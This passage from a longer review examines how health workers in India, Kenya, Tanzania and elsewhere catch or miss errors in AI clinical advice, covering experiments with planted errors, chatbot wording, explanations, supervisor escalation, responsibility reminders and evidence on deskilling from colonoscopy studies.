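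Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from images of wounds whether moisture had damaged the skin, first unaided and then with AI advice. Correct advice raised the odds of a correct decision tenfold, and wrong advice lowered them correspondingly. The overall effect of introducing the AI was unclear.

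### Doctors who missed a useless treatment

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether medical training helps doctors do better than the general public when a tool is faulty, using an invented disease and an invented drug. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients, whom an "AI" had labelled as highly or weakly sensitive to the drug. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the doctor rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

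The patients' labels had no bearing on their recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled weakly sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug that works:** share treated | 89% | 56% | |
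| Effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Useless drug:** share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors had enough information to notice that the drug was useless. On average, each treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and about 70% recovered in both groups. If the drug's effect had been anywhere near as large as they reported, the recovery rates would have clearly differed. Yet the doctors made the same mistakes as the anonymous internet users in an earlier experiment by the same team.

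The AI label does not explain all of this. The doctors might have rated the useless drug highly even without the AI, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. No group of doctors saw the patients without labels, which would have tested this. The clearest evidence of the faulty AI's effect is the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings, since the patients differed only in their labels.

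Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that the doctors may have had good reason to defer to the AI. Doctors learn to work within tested protocols, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested successfully. Because the disease was invented, they also couldn't use what they knew about real ones. The experiments therefore show that a medical degree doesn't reliably teach people to spot a faulty tool from its results, but they don't show whether knowing about a disease helps people spot bad advice about it. Vinas says in DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) that training in critical thinking has reduced people's tendency to see effects that are not there.

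Experience with the task itself seems to help more. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, accuracy was 80 to 82% at every level of experience. When they were wrong, it fell to 20% for inexperienced readers, 25% for moderately experienced readers and 46% for very experienced readers. A hospital that had observed these radiologists only when the tool was right could not have told which of them would do better when it was wrong.

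*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports an even stronger benefit of training among radiology residents, but only about 20 took part.

### What helps a worker catch an error

Knowledge of the particular condition is the best-supported predictor of whether someone detects wrong advice. The Tanzanian dispensers changed their answers more often for conditions they rarely saw, such as alcoholic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in heavy drinkers. In the wound experiment, Kücking and colleagues found that people who did well unaided, held relevant qualifications or had worked longer made more correct decisions, though each of these mattered much less than whether the advice was right. One ASHA read that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this and was confused,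 but decided it might be an update her training had not covered. A worker who knows less than the tool will often struggle to tell an error from a fact she never learned.

Confidence is less useful as a sign. Salim and colleagues thought that dispensers switched when they were unsure of their first answer, which suggests that confidence beforehand offers some protection, but confidence afterwards can be misleading. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot with 50 general practitioners, found that wrong advice about skin lesions cut correct diagnoses by 24 points while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7. Asking people whether they trust AI doesn't help much either. Trust did not predict accuracy in the wound experiment, and in the first drug experiment, doctors who thought the AI was reliable were no more influenced by its labels than the others.

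An error that is obvious to an expert may not be obvious to the person checking. The nursing students and nurses did worst when the algorithm was most wrong. Having a way to check may matter more than how obvious the error is. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more as the output becomes harder to verify independently. Njeri could use her stethoscope to check, but an ASHA reading about a vaccine schedule would need the manual or a nurse she could reach by phone.

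Checking also takes time. The Pakistani physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per written case, with no patient to examine. Consultations in the Kenyan trial lasted a median of 11 minutes, and the rural doctors in Pinggu often had two to four. The experiments in Pakistan, Tanzania and Rajasthan did not compare different time limits, so they don't show how many of the errors participants caught would be missed in a two-minute consultation. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving half the participants the same cases with a two-minute limit.

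## Changing the tool or the workflow so that errors are caught

Knowing about a condition helps people catch wrong advice, but training takes years, so developers and clinic managers have looked for something quicker. They have added explanations to the tool's output, changed its wording, passed hard questions to supervisors, and changed when the advice appears and how hard it is to ignore. Researchers have mostly asked whether health workers like and use these changes. Fewer have checked whether workers reject more of the wrong advice without also rejecting correct advice.

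### Explanations that workers misread

Developers add explanations so that a user can check how the tool reached its answer. If an explanation showed that a jaundice app was relying on the colour of the baby's blanket, a health worker could reject the diagnosis without knowing more about jaundice than the app. But she would have to suspect that the app could be wrong and be able to read the explanation.

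For *It cannot do all of my work* (2021), Okolo, Kamath and colleagues interviewed 21 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, after sending them a short video in which a health worker scans a sick baby with her phone and an app diagnoses pneumonia. The script mentioned that the app sometimes made mistakes. The workers often assumed that the machine's expertise was greater than their own, yet they expected to notice when it was wrong. They usually planned to correct it by repeating the scan until the app gave the diagnosis they believed was right.

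At best, that procedure gives the worker her own diagnosis back. She would also repeat the scan only when she disagreed with the result, so a mistake that she and the app both made would be accepted after the first scan.

A later study in the same region tested explanations directly. Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, asked 35 community health workers to photograph a doll coloured yellow to look jaundiced. A prototype with no real AI then displayed a preset diagnosis, such as moderate or severe jaundice, and two explanatory pictures. The researchers based the pictures on LIME and SHAP, two standard methods for marking which parts of an image led a classifier to its answer. They had removed the red that these methods normally use, because health leaflets in the area use red for danger.

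All the workers struggled with the pictures. Most thought the marked areas were the parts of the baby that had jaundice, when they were the parts the app had supposedly relied on. Only one worker in 35 understood the colour scale. One picture showed the same doll at three levels of severity, and some workers saw a baby getting sicker or several different babies. When the researchers added "95% confidence" to a label, one worker read it as a body temperature, since Indian thermometers usually show Fahrenheit.

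The researchers redesigned the pictures during the study, trying pink, then circles and squares instead of colours, then plain text. Removing the colours helped a few workers, but most still read the circled areas as symptoms.

More importantly for oversight, when an explanation contradicted what the workers knew, they started to doubt themselves instead of the app. Most had trusted its diagnosis from the start, and the explanations strengthened that trust. The workers wanted explanations mainly to learn about jaundice and to convince families that a baby needed a doctor. Those are good reasons to include them, but a picture that helps convince a family will also do so when the diagnosis is wrong.

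One worker's misunderstanding was more useful. The closest Hindi word for "predicted" also means "prophecy", and she took it to mean that the app's answer was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real diagnosis. Okolo and colleagues discuss this as a language barrier, but her interpretation is close to what a developer would want her to believe.

The doll was always yellow and the app always found jaundice, so the study doesn't show how many wrong diagnoses the workers would have accepted with or without explanations.

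Ramjee and colleagues mention another approach, "explorable" explanations, which let ASHAs compare how they expect an AI to behave with how it does behave. With a jaundice app, for example, a worker might photograph the same baby in dim light and see whether the diagnosis changed. They say the method reduces over-reliance but give no figures. The approach is promising because it gives the worker something to do, much as the stethoscope did for Njeri, and doesn't require her to read a diagram. But it teaches her only how the app behaves, and a diagnosis that stays the same in every light may still be wrong.

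### Who the chatbot sounds like

In the Rajasthan experiment with 61 ASHAs, in which half of a chatbot's answers were wrong, Wadhwa and colleagues also tested wording by writing each answer in four voices. One gave only the information, one cited what most ASHAs in the area did, with an invented percentage, one described a fellow ASHA, sometimes by name, and one cited health department guidelines. Each ASHA first chose between pairs of chatbots with different voices, and each chatbot appeared in 61 comparisons. She then judged answers to clear questions from two of the chatbots and answers to contested questions from the other two. The table converts the published percentages into counts.

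| Voice | Comparisons won (of 61) | Clear: right advice followed | Clear: wrong advice followed | Contested: right advice followed | Contested: wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22 | 9 of 11 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 14 | 8 of 15 |
| What most ASHAs do | 36 | 13 of 15 | 8 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 12 of 15 |
| Story about a fellow ASHA | 53 | 9 of 12 | 18 of 20 | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
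| Health department | 11 | 19 of 21 | 1 of 11 | 16 of 18 | 1 of 14 |

The ASHAs liked the stories best and the official voice least. They followed nearly all the right answers from both, but they also followed 34 of the 36 wrong answers told as stories, compared with only 2 of the 25 wrong answers from the "health department". The groups are small, but chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. Discrimination with the official voice was about 81 points on clear questions and 82 on contested ones. With stories it was slightly below zero on both, so stories were a danger even on clear questions. With the neutral voice it was 26 points on clear questions and 32 on contested ones. With the voice that reported what most ASHAs do, it fell from about 30 on clear questions to about −9 on contested ones. Each figure is based on few answers, so part of that drop may be due to chance.

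In the earlier example with Kenya's mix of safe and unsafe advice, letting the ASHAs filter the advice was worthwhile only if an unsafe piece did more than about eight times as much harm as a safe piece did good. At the follow rates for the official voice, that threshold drops to about 2.4 times.

Wadhwa and colleagues think that a stiff, official tone helped the ASHAs spot mistakes by making them slow down. One said she already knew the answer, but the formal style made her compare the tool's output with what she knew, and then she saw the error. Stories had the opposite effect. Another ASHA, unsure what to do, reasoned that a colleague who worked in the same kind of village must be right.

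Another possible explanation is that the voices changed the claim as well as the tone. On the question of a family that resists a hospital birth, the wrong answer in the official voice was that department guidelines tell ASHAs not to insist, which a trained ASHA can recognise as false. The wrong answer told as a story was that an ASHA at the local health centre had stopped counselling such a family, which may well have happened somewhere. If this explains much of the result, the official voice would help least with guidance the ASHA never learned, which is where a weak overseer most needs help.

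Official backing seems to have made the ASHAs who used ASHABot less critical of it, though no one tested this by planting errors. Its welcome messages stressed a partnership with the state health ministry, and the ASHAs trusted it more because of that. One told Ramjee and colleagues that whatever the government says is correct.

The official voice might also discourage ASHAs from asking questions, which would protect them from the chatbot's errors but also deprive them of its help. One ASHA said the voice seemed to be checking her instead of helping her. Another had stopped asking her supervisor about mistakes after he scolded her in front of 15 colleagues for a typing error. She liked the friendly version because it wouldn't scold her.

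Wadhwa and colleagues suggest a chatbot that talks like a colleague while the user is exploring and switches to an official voice, with a citation, when she asks about a dose or a referral. They also suggest putting a story and a guideline in the same message. They have not tested either idea, and users might trust a message with both as uncritically as they trust stories. The official voice may also lose its effect once people get used to it, which the experiment could not show because it used still images of single exchanges. A real chatbot would also need true stories, because inventing a colleague to support its advice would be fabricating evidence.

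Tools that coach workers in what to say carry the same risk. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a paper on AI role-play training for health workers in rural India, warns that scripted responses presented as definitive answers could lead to similar over-reliance.

### Passing questions to a supervisor

A tool can also pass a question to someone better informed. ASHABot forwarded questions it could not answer to nurse-midwives, waited for at least three relevant replies, and then sent the ASHA the most common one. If the replies were tied or too few, it asked more nurse-midwives. Doctors checked the nurse-midwives' answers before adding them to the library.

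Over 107 days, the ASHAs sent 1,612 clinical messages, and the bot replied "I don't know" to 264 of them. It then sent the 15 nurse-midwives 6,915 requests for help, or about four a day each. They agreed to look at 1,491 and sent 788 messages in reply. Only 19 of the 264 questions reached an agreed answer. These answers took an average of 59 hours, by which time the ASHA had usually found the answer some other way.

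The nurse-midwives had little reason to do better. They weren't paid for answering, and some thought the questions were too basic. Others ignored questions they were unsure about because they didn't want their uncertainty on record. The nurse-midwives also couldn't ask the ASHA follow-up questions. One skipped a question about how much walking was safe in pregnancy because the answer depended on whether the pregnancy was high-risk, which wasn't stated in the question.

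The system sent supervisors only the questions that the bot could not answer, so it would have missed the most dangerous answers even if every supervisor had replied at once. In the pilot, staff of Khushi Baby, the organisation that helped build the bot, reviewed 374 replies. They marked 75 as "I don't know" and 9 as inaccurate, and supervisors would not have seen those 9.

The field deployment probably produced wrong answers too. The bot answered about 1,350 clinical questions by itself. If 3% of those answers were inaccurate, as in the pilot, the ASHAs received about 40 wrong ones. The true number may be lower because the team had fixed the problems it found, or higher because a doctor who checked 100 of the bot's answers before the deployment scored their accuracy at only 85%. Yet in interviews, the ASHAs described only two answers that had conflicted with what they knew, and the bot was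 right both times.

Both came from the ASHA who used the bot most. One concerned iron tablets, which she believed people should take at night after food. The bot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach. She asked her nurse-midwife, who agreed with her, so she kept her belief. Iron is absorbed better on an empty stomach, although many people take it with food to avoid nausea, so the mistake was probably minor. But the ASHA did what she had been trained to do when in doubt, and the check led her to reject correct advice.

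She had asked one supervisor directly, outside the bot's pooling system. Would pooling have helped? If each of three supervisors is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability:

*p³ + 3p²(1 − p)*

When each of three supervisors is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. But when each is right only 40% of the time, because most of them share a false belief, the majority is right 35% of the time. Pooling their answers therefore corrects individual mistakes but reinforces common misconceptions. Nurse-midwives in one district have had much the same training, so a mistaken belief about iron tablets may well be common among them.

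The ASHAs said that if ASHABot and a nurse-midwife disagreed, they would be more inclined to believe the bot. One recalled a nurse-midwife who gave a pregnant woman a deworming drug three months too early. In the iron-tablet case, however, the ASHA believed the supervisor, who agreed with what the ASHA already thought. This was a single case, but that agreement may have mattered more than who had the better training.

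### Drafting first, and choosing when to interrupt

People seem to defer less to advice when they have already formed a view, which is a reason to have the worker decide first. In Abaluck and colleagues' study in Kano, health workers wrote a complete plan before they saw the model's comments, and they still followed bad recommendations nearly as often as good ones. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so writing a plan first may have helped, but not enough.

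Having the clinician draft first also has a drawback in a working clinic. Penda found that advice at the end of a visit came too late to change the plan easily. As a compromise, it later ran checks field by field, so that the model commented after the clinician had written down her own diagnosis but usually before she had acted on it.

How often the tool should interrupt is a separate choice. A tool that raises more alerts covers more errors, but clinicians read a smaller share of its alerts. Suppose a sensitive setting produces 300 alerts and flags 90 of 100 serious problems. If clinicians read a third of the alerts, they will see about 30 of the problems. If a stricter setting produces 120 alerts and flags 70 of the problems, clinicians who read nine alerts in ten will see about 63. The stricter setting is better here, but it raises no alert for 30 of the problems, and a green tick beside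 those cases may wrongly reassure the clinician.

### Coaching clinicians to clear red alerts

Penda's managers also coached clinicians and told them how their "left in red" rates compared with their colleagues'. Those rates later fell, though not only because of the coaching, since Penda made the software faster in the same period. Even so, managers can clearly get clinicians to respond to alerts.

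The colour disappears when a clinician follows the alert, even if the alert was wrong. Following a wrong alert therefore improves her ranking as much as following a correct one. If she correctly refuses an alert, she gains nothing and may fall behind a colleague who followed it.

In the panel's review of 1,000 red alerts from the later Kenyan trial, clinicians at least partly followed 712 of the 918 safe alerts and 25 of the 42 unsafe ones. If rankings pushed both rates up to 95%, clinicians would act on about 160 more safe alerts and 15 more unsafe ones. Patients would gain overall unless an unsafe alert did more than about 11 times as much harm as a safe one did good. Discrimination, the gap between the two rates, would fall from 18 points to zero.

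So Penda's policy may have been good for patients while the tool was mostly right, as its managers had judged it to be. But the policy works by weakening the human check, and it becomes dangerous if the tool gets worse, for instance after a software update or when a clinic starts seeing a different kind of patient. Managers would also lose a warning sign, because staff competing to clear alerts have less reason to complain about silly ones, as Penda's clinicians did when alerts called for tests their clinics did not have.

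The ranking would be fairer if clinicians could close a red alert by giving a reason for disagreeing, and if that counted as a response. Doctors could then review a random sample of closed alerts and credit clinicians for following good advice and for refusing bad advice. This would take more work than counting alerts by colour. The reviewers would also have to be willing to accept a good reason for refusing, and the Kenyan panel rarely approved of a refusal when it considered the advice safe.

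### Dividing responsibility between doctor and AI

Managers could instead tell clinicians that they are answerable for the result. Liu and Wu tested this in an online experiment between December 2025 and January 2026, reported in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They randomly assigned 105 licensed hospital physicians to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group. For each of ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam, the physicians gave a diagnosis and then saw advice and reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They could revise their diagnosis if it differed from the model's.

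One group was told that the physician bore full responsibility, and another was told that the physician and the AI's developers shared it equally. A third group, which the researchers call "dynamic", saw reminders about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group received no such instructions. The confidence gap in the table is the difference between how sure physicians were and how often they were right, on a scale from 0 to 1.

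| Responsibility | Final diagnoses correct | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference. Most health workers already carry that responsibility, so the result is discouraging for clinics that hope to improve oversight by stressing it. Sharing responsibility appeared to lower accuracy, though that could be chance, and it clearly left physicians overconfident. The reminder at the moment of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points over the control group. The confidence gap with the reminder was 0.04, which is smaller than chance alone would normally produce over ten cases, perhaps because some physicians' overconfidence cancelled out others' underconfidence. The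 ranking of the groups is therefore more informative than the exact figure.

The groups did about equally well before they saw the advice, so the differences arose in how they used it. The shared and reminder groups both revised their diagnoses more often than the control group, but the revisions helped the reminder group and, if anything, hurt the shared group. That suggests the reminder helped physicians choose which advice to accept. Liu and Wu do not separately report how often physicians followed right and wrong advice, however, so their results can't confirm it.

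The experiment also did not include a reminder that left out responsibility. A message that read only "you and the AI disagree, look again" might have worked just as well. If so, a clinic could use such a reminder without settling the legal question of who is to blame. The experiment had only 24 physicians in each group and used exam questions instead of patients, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone builds the reminder into a tool for village doctors.

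Liu and Wu suggest that people take less care when they share the blame. They did not measure this, but there is a hint of it in Rajasthan, where a few nurse-midwives felt less liable for their ASHABot answers because the bot combined them with other people's. Individual blame also caused problems there, since fear of looking ignorant kept others from replying.

A reminder that appears only when the physician and the AI disagree also can't help when both make the same mistake. In this experiment, a physician whose diagnosis matched the AI's went straight on to the next case. Such a reminder would not have appeared in the 2024 Nairobi cases where the tool endorsed the clinician's mistake.

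## Following whether health workers lose or gain skill

A health worker who catches a tool's mistakes in her first month may catch fewer after a year, because she has had less practice deciding for herself. She may also catch more, having learned some medicine from reading hundreds of the tool's comments. Most experiments with planted errors last a single session, so they provide little evidence about which outcome to expect.

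### Lost, never learned or unused

*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling in the strict sense, as the decline of skills that clinicians had already acquired, caused by practising less on their own. People also use the word when a worker starts her career with a tool and never learns to work without it, or when she has the skill but stops using it while the tool is on because she expects the software to detect anything important.

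A worker may go along with a tool's mistakes because she has lost a skill, never learned it, or stopped using it. These problems look the same in a log but need different remedies. Practice may restore a lost skill, but a worker who never learned it needs teaching, and one who has stopped using it needs a reason to look for herself.

| | Unaided score before the tool | Unaided score after a year with it | Errors caught while the tool is on |
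|---|---|---|---|
| Skill lost | High | Low | Few |
| Skill never learned | Low | Low, while colleagues without the tool improve | Few |
| Skill unused | High | High | Few |

To separate them, researchers have to test workers without the tool before they receive it, while they are using it and some time after they lose it. They also need to test a similar group that never has the tool:

*effect on skill = change in users' unaided score − change in non-users' unaided score*

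The comparison group matters most for people who are still learning. Suppose new health workers' unaided scores rise from 50% to 55% in a year with the tool and from 50% to 65% in a year without it. The tool's users have improved, but by 10 points less than they would have without it. With 50 workers in each group, each answering 20 written cases before and 20 after, researchers could measure this difference to within about 6 points, or a little less precisely if workers vary in how much they change.

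### Fewer first alerts in Nairobi

The main evidence that health workers learn from a tool comes from AI Consult at Penda's clinics. Among clinicians who saw the alerts, the share of visits in which any category's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% in eleven weeks, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among clinicians who did not see them. For treatment alone, the share fell by 10 to 15 percentage points. The tool had not yet commented on the treatment when it gave that first signal, so Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned from its earlier advice and gained substantial skill.

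A change in the season's illnesses or in the model's instructions is an unlikely explanation, because it would also have affected the group without alerts. Early comments on a patient's history might have led to a better treatment plan later in the same visit, but that can't be the whole explanation, because red first signals also became rarer for the history itself.

Clinicians may instead have learned to write notes that avoided red signals. The tool assessed only the written record, and Penda's managers were coaching clinicians and ranking them by how many visits they left in red, so clinicians had good reason to include the expected details from the start. The median note of those who saw alerts grew from about 500 characters at the start to 600 at the end. Length alone can't explain the fall in red signals, because the other group's notes grew nearly as much, from 400 to 490 characters,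 and its first signals did not improve. The added details may have recorded extra care or only described the same care more fully.

Korom and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it, when they discuss using language models to grade the final notes. This concern applies at least as much to the first signals, because the clinicians learned from the same model that was used to grade their work. The physicians' grades don't resolve this concern, because the physicians saw the records only after clinicians had responded to the alerts.

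Nobody tested the clinicians' skill without the tool. Penda could have hidden the alerts from its trained clinicians for a month and sent actors with scripted illnesses to both groups. If the trained clinicians had asked better questions and chosen better treatments than the other group, that would have been good evidence of learning that didn't depend on how they wrote their notes.

The later randomised trial may have come close to such a test by accident. It began on 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout ended, in the same network of clinics. If the researchers assigned clinicians without regard to who had already seen the alerts, much of the control group had probably just lost them. Comparing those clinicians with controls who had never seen the alerts would show whether any of the improvement lasted. Agweyu and colleagues planned subgroup analyses by the patient's age, the condition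 and the time of the visit, not by whether clinicians had seen the alerts before. They warn that sustained reliance on such tools could erode skills, and they call for research into designs that keep clinicians reasoning.

### Protocol tools that nobody took away

No direct measurements of deskilling in rural health workers are available. A search found no studies that tested them after a protocol tool broke down or a programme withdrew it, although some programmes may have unpublished records.

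The closest evidence comes from Rwanda, where health centres used a digital protocol together with rapid tests and mentoring. According to *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, antibiotic prescriptions for children aged 14 or under fell by half in one analysis and by nearly two-thirds in another. The improvement appeared to last for ten months. But the workers had the tool throughout, so the prescribing records can't show whether nurses learned which coughs need no antibiotic or just followed the screen.

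Programmes like this one could use tablet failures to study whether health workers lose or gain skill. When a tablet fails, an experienced user has to treat the next few children from memory, and a researcher could compare her prescriptions with those of nurses who never had the tool. Visits in which she chose not to open the app would be less useful, because she probably skips it when the clinic is busy or the case looks easy.

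Interviews with users of electronic childhood-illness tools deal more with confidence than with learning. In *Challenges of using e-health technologies to support clinical care in rural Africa*, South African nurses said that the tool led them through each examination and made them confident that they had done everything. One liked that it "tells you if you have omitted something" and would not let her continue until she had filled the gap. A nurse who completes every step with hundreds of children may learn the steps by heart, or she may stop trying to remember them because the tablet will remind her, and her confidence would be much the same in either case.

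*Large-scale implementation of electronic Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (eIMCI)* reports that some health workers in Burkina Faso said using a tablet motivated them and made them feel more advanced than other facilities. One villager said that nurses now touched the children much more often than before. That suggests the nurses were examining children more thoroughly, which at least gives them practice. In Dar es Salaam, Shao, Rambaud-Althaus and colleagues (2015), in *Can smartphones and tablets improve the management of childhood illness in Tanzania?*, studied what helped and hindered health workers in taking up such a tool, rather than what it taught them.

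Some workers had no earlier skill to lose. *SMARTHealth India* describes ASHAs who used a tablet to assess villagers' risk of heart disease. One said that usually only specialists could talk about such things, but that with the tablet she could tell people their present and future risk. Without it, she might be no worse at the task than before. The danger is that she could use the tablet for years without learning to recognise a risk score that makes no sense.

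### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

The best-known measurement of unaided skill after AI use comes from colonoscopy specialists in Poland. These doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres that introduced growth-spotting software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points with a plausible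 range of 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

The study was observational and had no comparison centre that went without AI. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Poland had also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that the heavier workload could explain the fall. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors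 spent looking, which would have helped to test both ideas.

The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. Their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved before they had the software. Randomised trials find that AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points on average, so something seems to have lowered detection in these examinations too. The doctors may have been searching less carefully with or without AI, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

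The drop was also uneven. The five women among the doctors performed about a quarter of the examinations but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the drop. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. They started well above their colleagues, so part of the change may be a return to normal after an unusually good three months. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matters more for cancer, did not change.

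van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter published under the study's own title, call the change "skill reallocation". In their view, doctors who can rely on software to spot growths may spend more attention on other parts of the examination, which is harmful only if they can no longer cope when the software is absent or wrong. That is a reasonable distinction, but the study did not measure whether the doctors did anything else better. Budzyń and colleagues replied in the same correspondence that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is real.

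### What happened after the software was gone

In a later Norwegian trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Seven of the doctors were inexperienced, having previously performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian and Polish rates are not directly comparable.

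| Examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while using it on other days | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Afterwards, neither group's performance differed detectably from its starting level. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, appearing while doctors alternate between working with and without AI and fading once the AI is gone. A temporary effect would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill.

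The trial can't rule out a smaller loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a true rate of about 23% to 31% after withdrawal. The inexperienced doctors' result is harder to interpret because they were still learning. Their examinations after withdrawal took place an average of 17 months after those before AI, and they might have improved over that time without any software. Because the trial had no group that trained without AI, we can't tell whether a flat result means that the tool did no harm or that it slowed their learning.

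Other research on trainees leaves the same gap. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines randomised trials and finds that trainees detect more adenomas with AI, but none of the trials tested them later without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who had learned with AI did better in later independent work. But they studied only six endoscopists, so one or two talented people could have made the difference.

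A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the study a reassuring signal. According to Pedersen and colleagues' summary, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas learned faster, while the learning curves of weaker ones did not change significantly. If health workers follow the same pattern, the weaker ones, who most need to learn from a tool, will benefit least.

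### From specialists to village clinics

The colonoscopy results may not apply to community health workers. The Polish doctors had decades of practice, so they had a high level of skill to lose and habits that might return quickly once the software was gone. A worker with a few weeks of training has neither. Her unaided score on heart risk or newborn jaundice may be close to guessing before she gets the tool. If so, an unchanged score a year later would mean that she had learned nothing, rather than kept a skill she already had.

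The tasks also differ, since spotting polyps on a screen depends heavily on sustained attention, which can slip within weeks, while deciding whether a feverish child needs hospital depends more on knowing the danger signs and how to examine for them. A protocol tool makes the worker rehearse those steps with every child, so she could learn more from it than a specialist learns from polyp-marking software. Village doctors and clinical officers, who have treated patients on their own for years, probably have more skill to lose than ASHAs do.

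Any loss matters for oversight because, as the planted-error experiments suggest, people who know a condition are better at spotting wrong advice about it. To stop an error, a worker has to look at the advice critically and then know enough to see what is wrong:

*share of errors caught = chance that she checks × chance that she recognises the error when she checks*

Suppose a health worker at first checks 60% of a tool's advice and recognises 70% of the errors in what she checks, so she catches 42% of all errors. After a year with a tool that is usually right, she checks 40% and recognises 55%, so she catches 22%. The share she catches has fallen by almost half, although her checking has fallen by only a third and her recognition of errors by about a fifth. Testing her without the tool would detect only the loss of knowledge, so the clinic would also have to repeat a test with errors planted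 in the tool's advice to detect the drop in checking.

van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, either in routine work or in simulation. In a hospital with experienced specialists, a day without the software may cost patients little. In a village clinic, it could mean that a child with pneumonia goes home untreated, so written cases or actors would be a safer way for health workers to practise.

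## Measuring whether patients do better

A health worker can follow good advice, reject bad advice and keep her skills without her patients recovering any faster. Many illnesses clear up whatever she does, and others need drugs or hospital care that she can't provide. Researchers have to follow patients to find out whether a tool helps them, and the trials that have done so have had conflicting results.

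### Fewer errors in the notes

The error figures from Nairobi are encouraging. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians who saw AI Consult's alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who did not, based on physicians' grading of their notes. That is one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits, and one fewer with a treatment error for every 14. Errors in taking the patient's history fell by 32% and errors in ordering tests by 10%. Across all of Penda's clinics, the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

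Penda's staff also phoned patients after their visits. Of those whose clinician had seen the alerts, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. OpenAI, which makes the model behind the tool, funded the study and employed seven of its authors.

The later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues was more independent because none of its authors worked at OpenAI, though three had also worked on the earlier study. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have the tool and 51 to work without it, then phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two family physicians judged each reported problem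 without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool.

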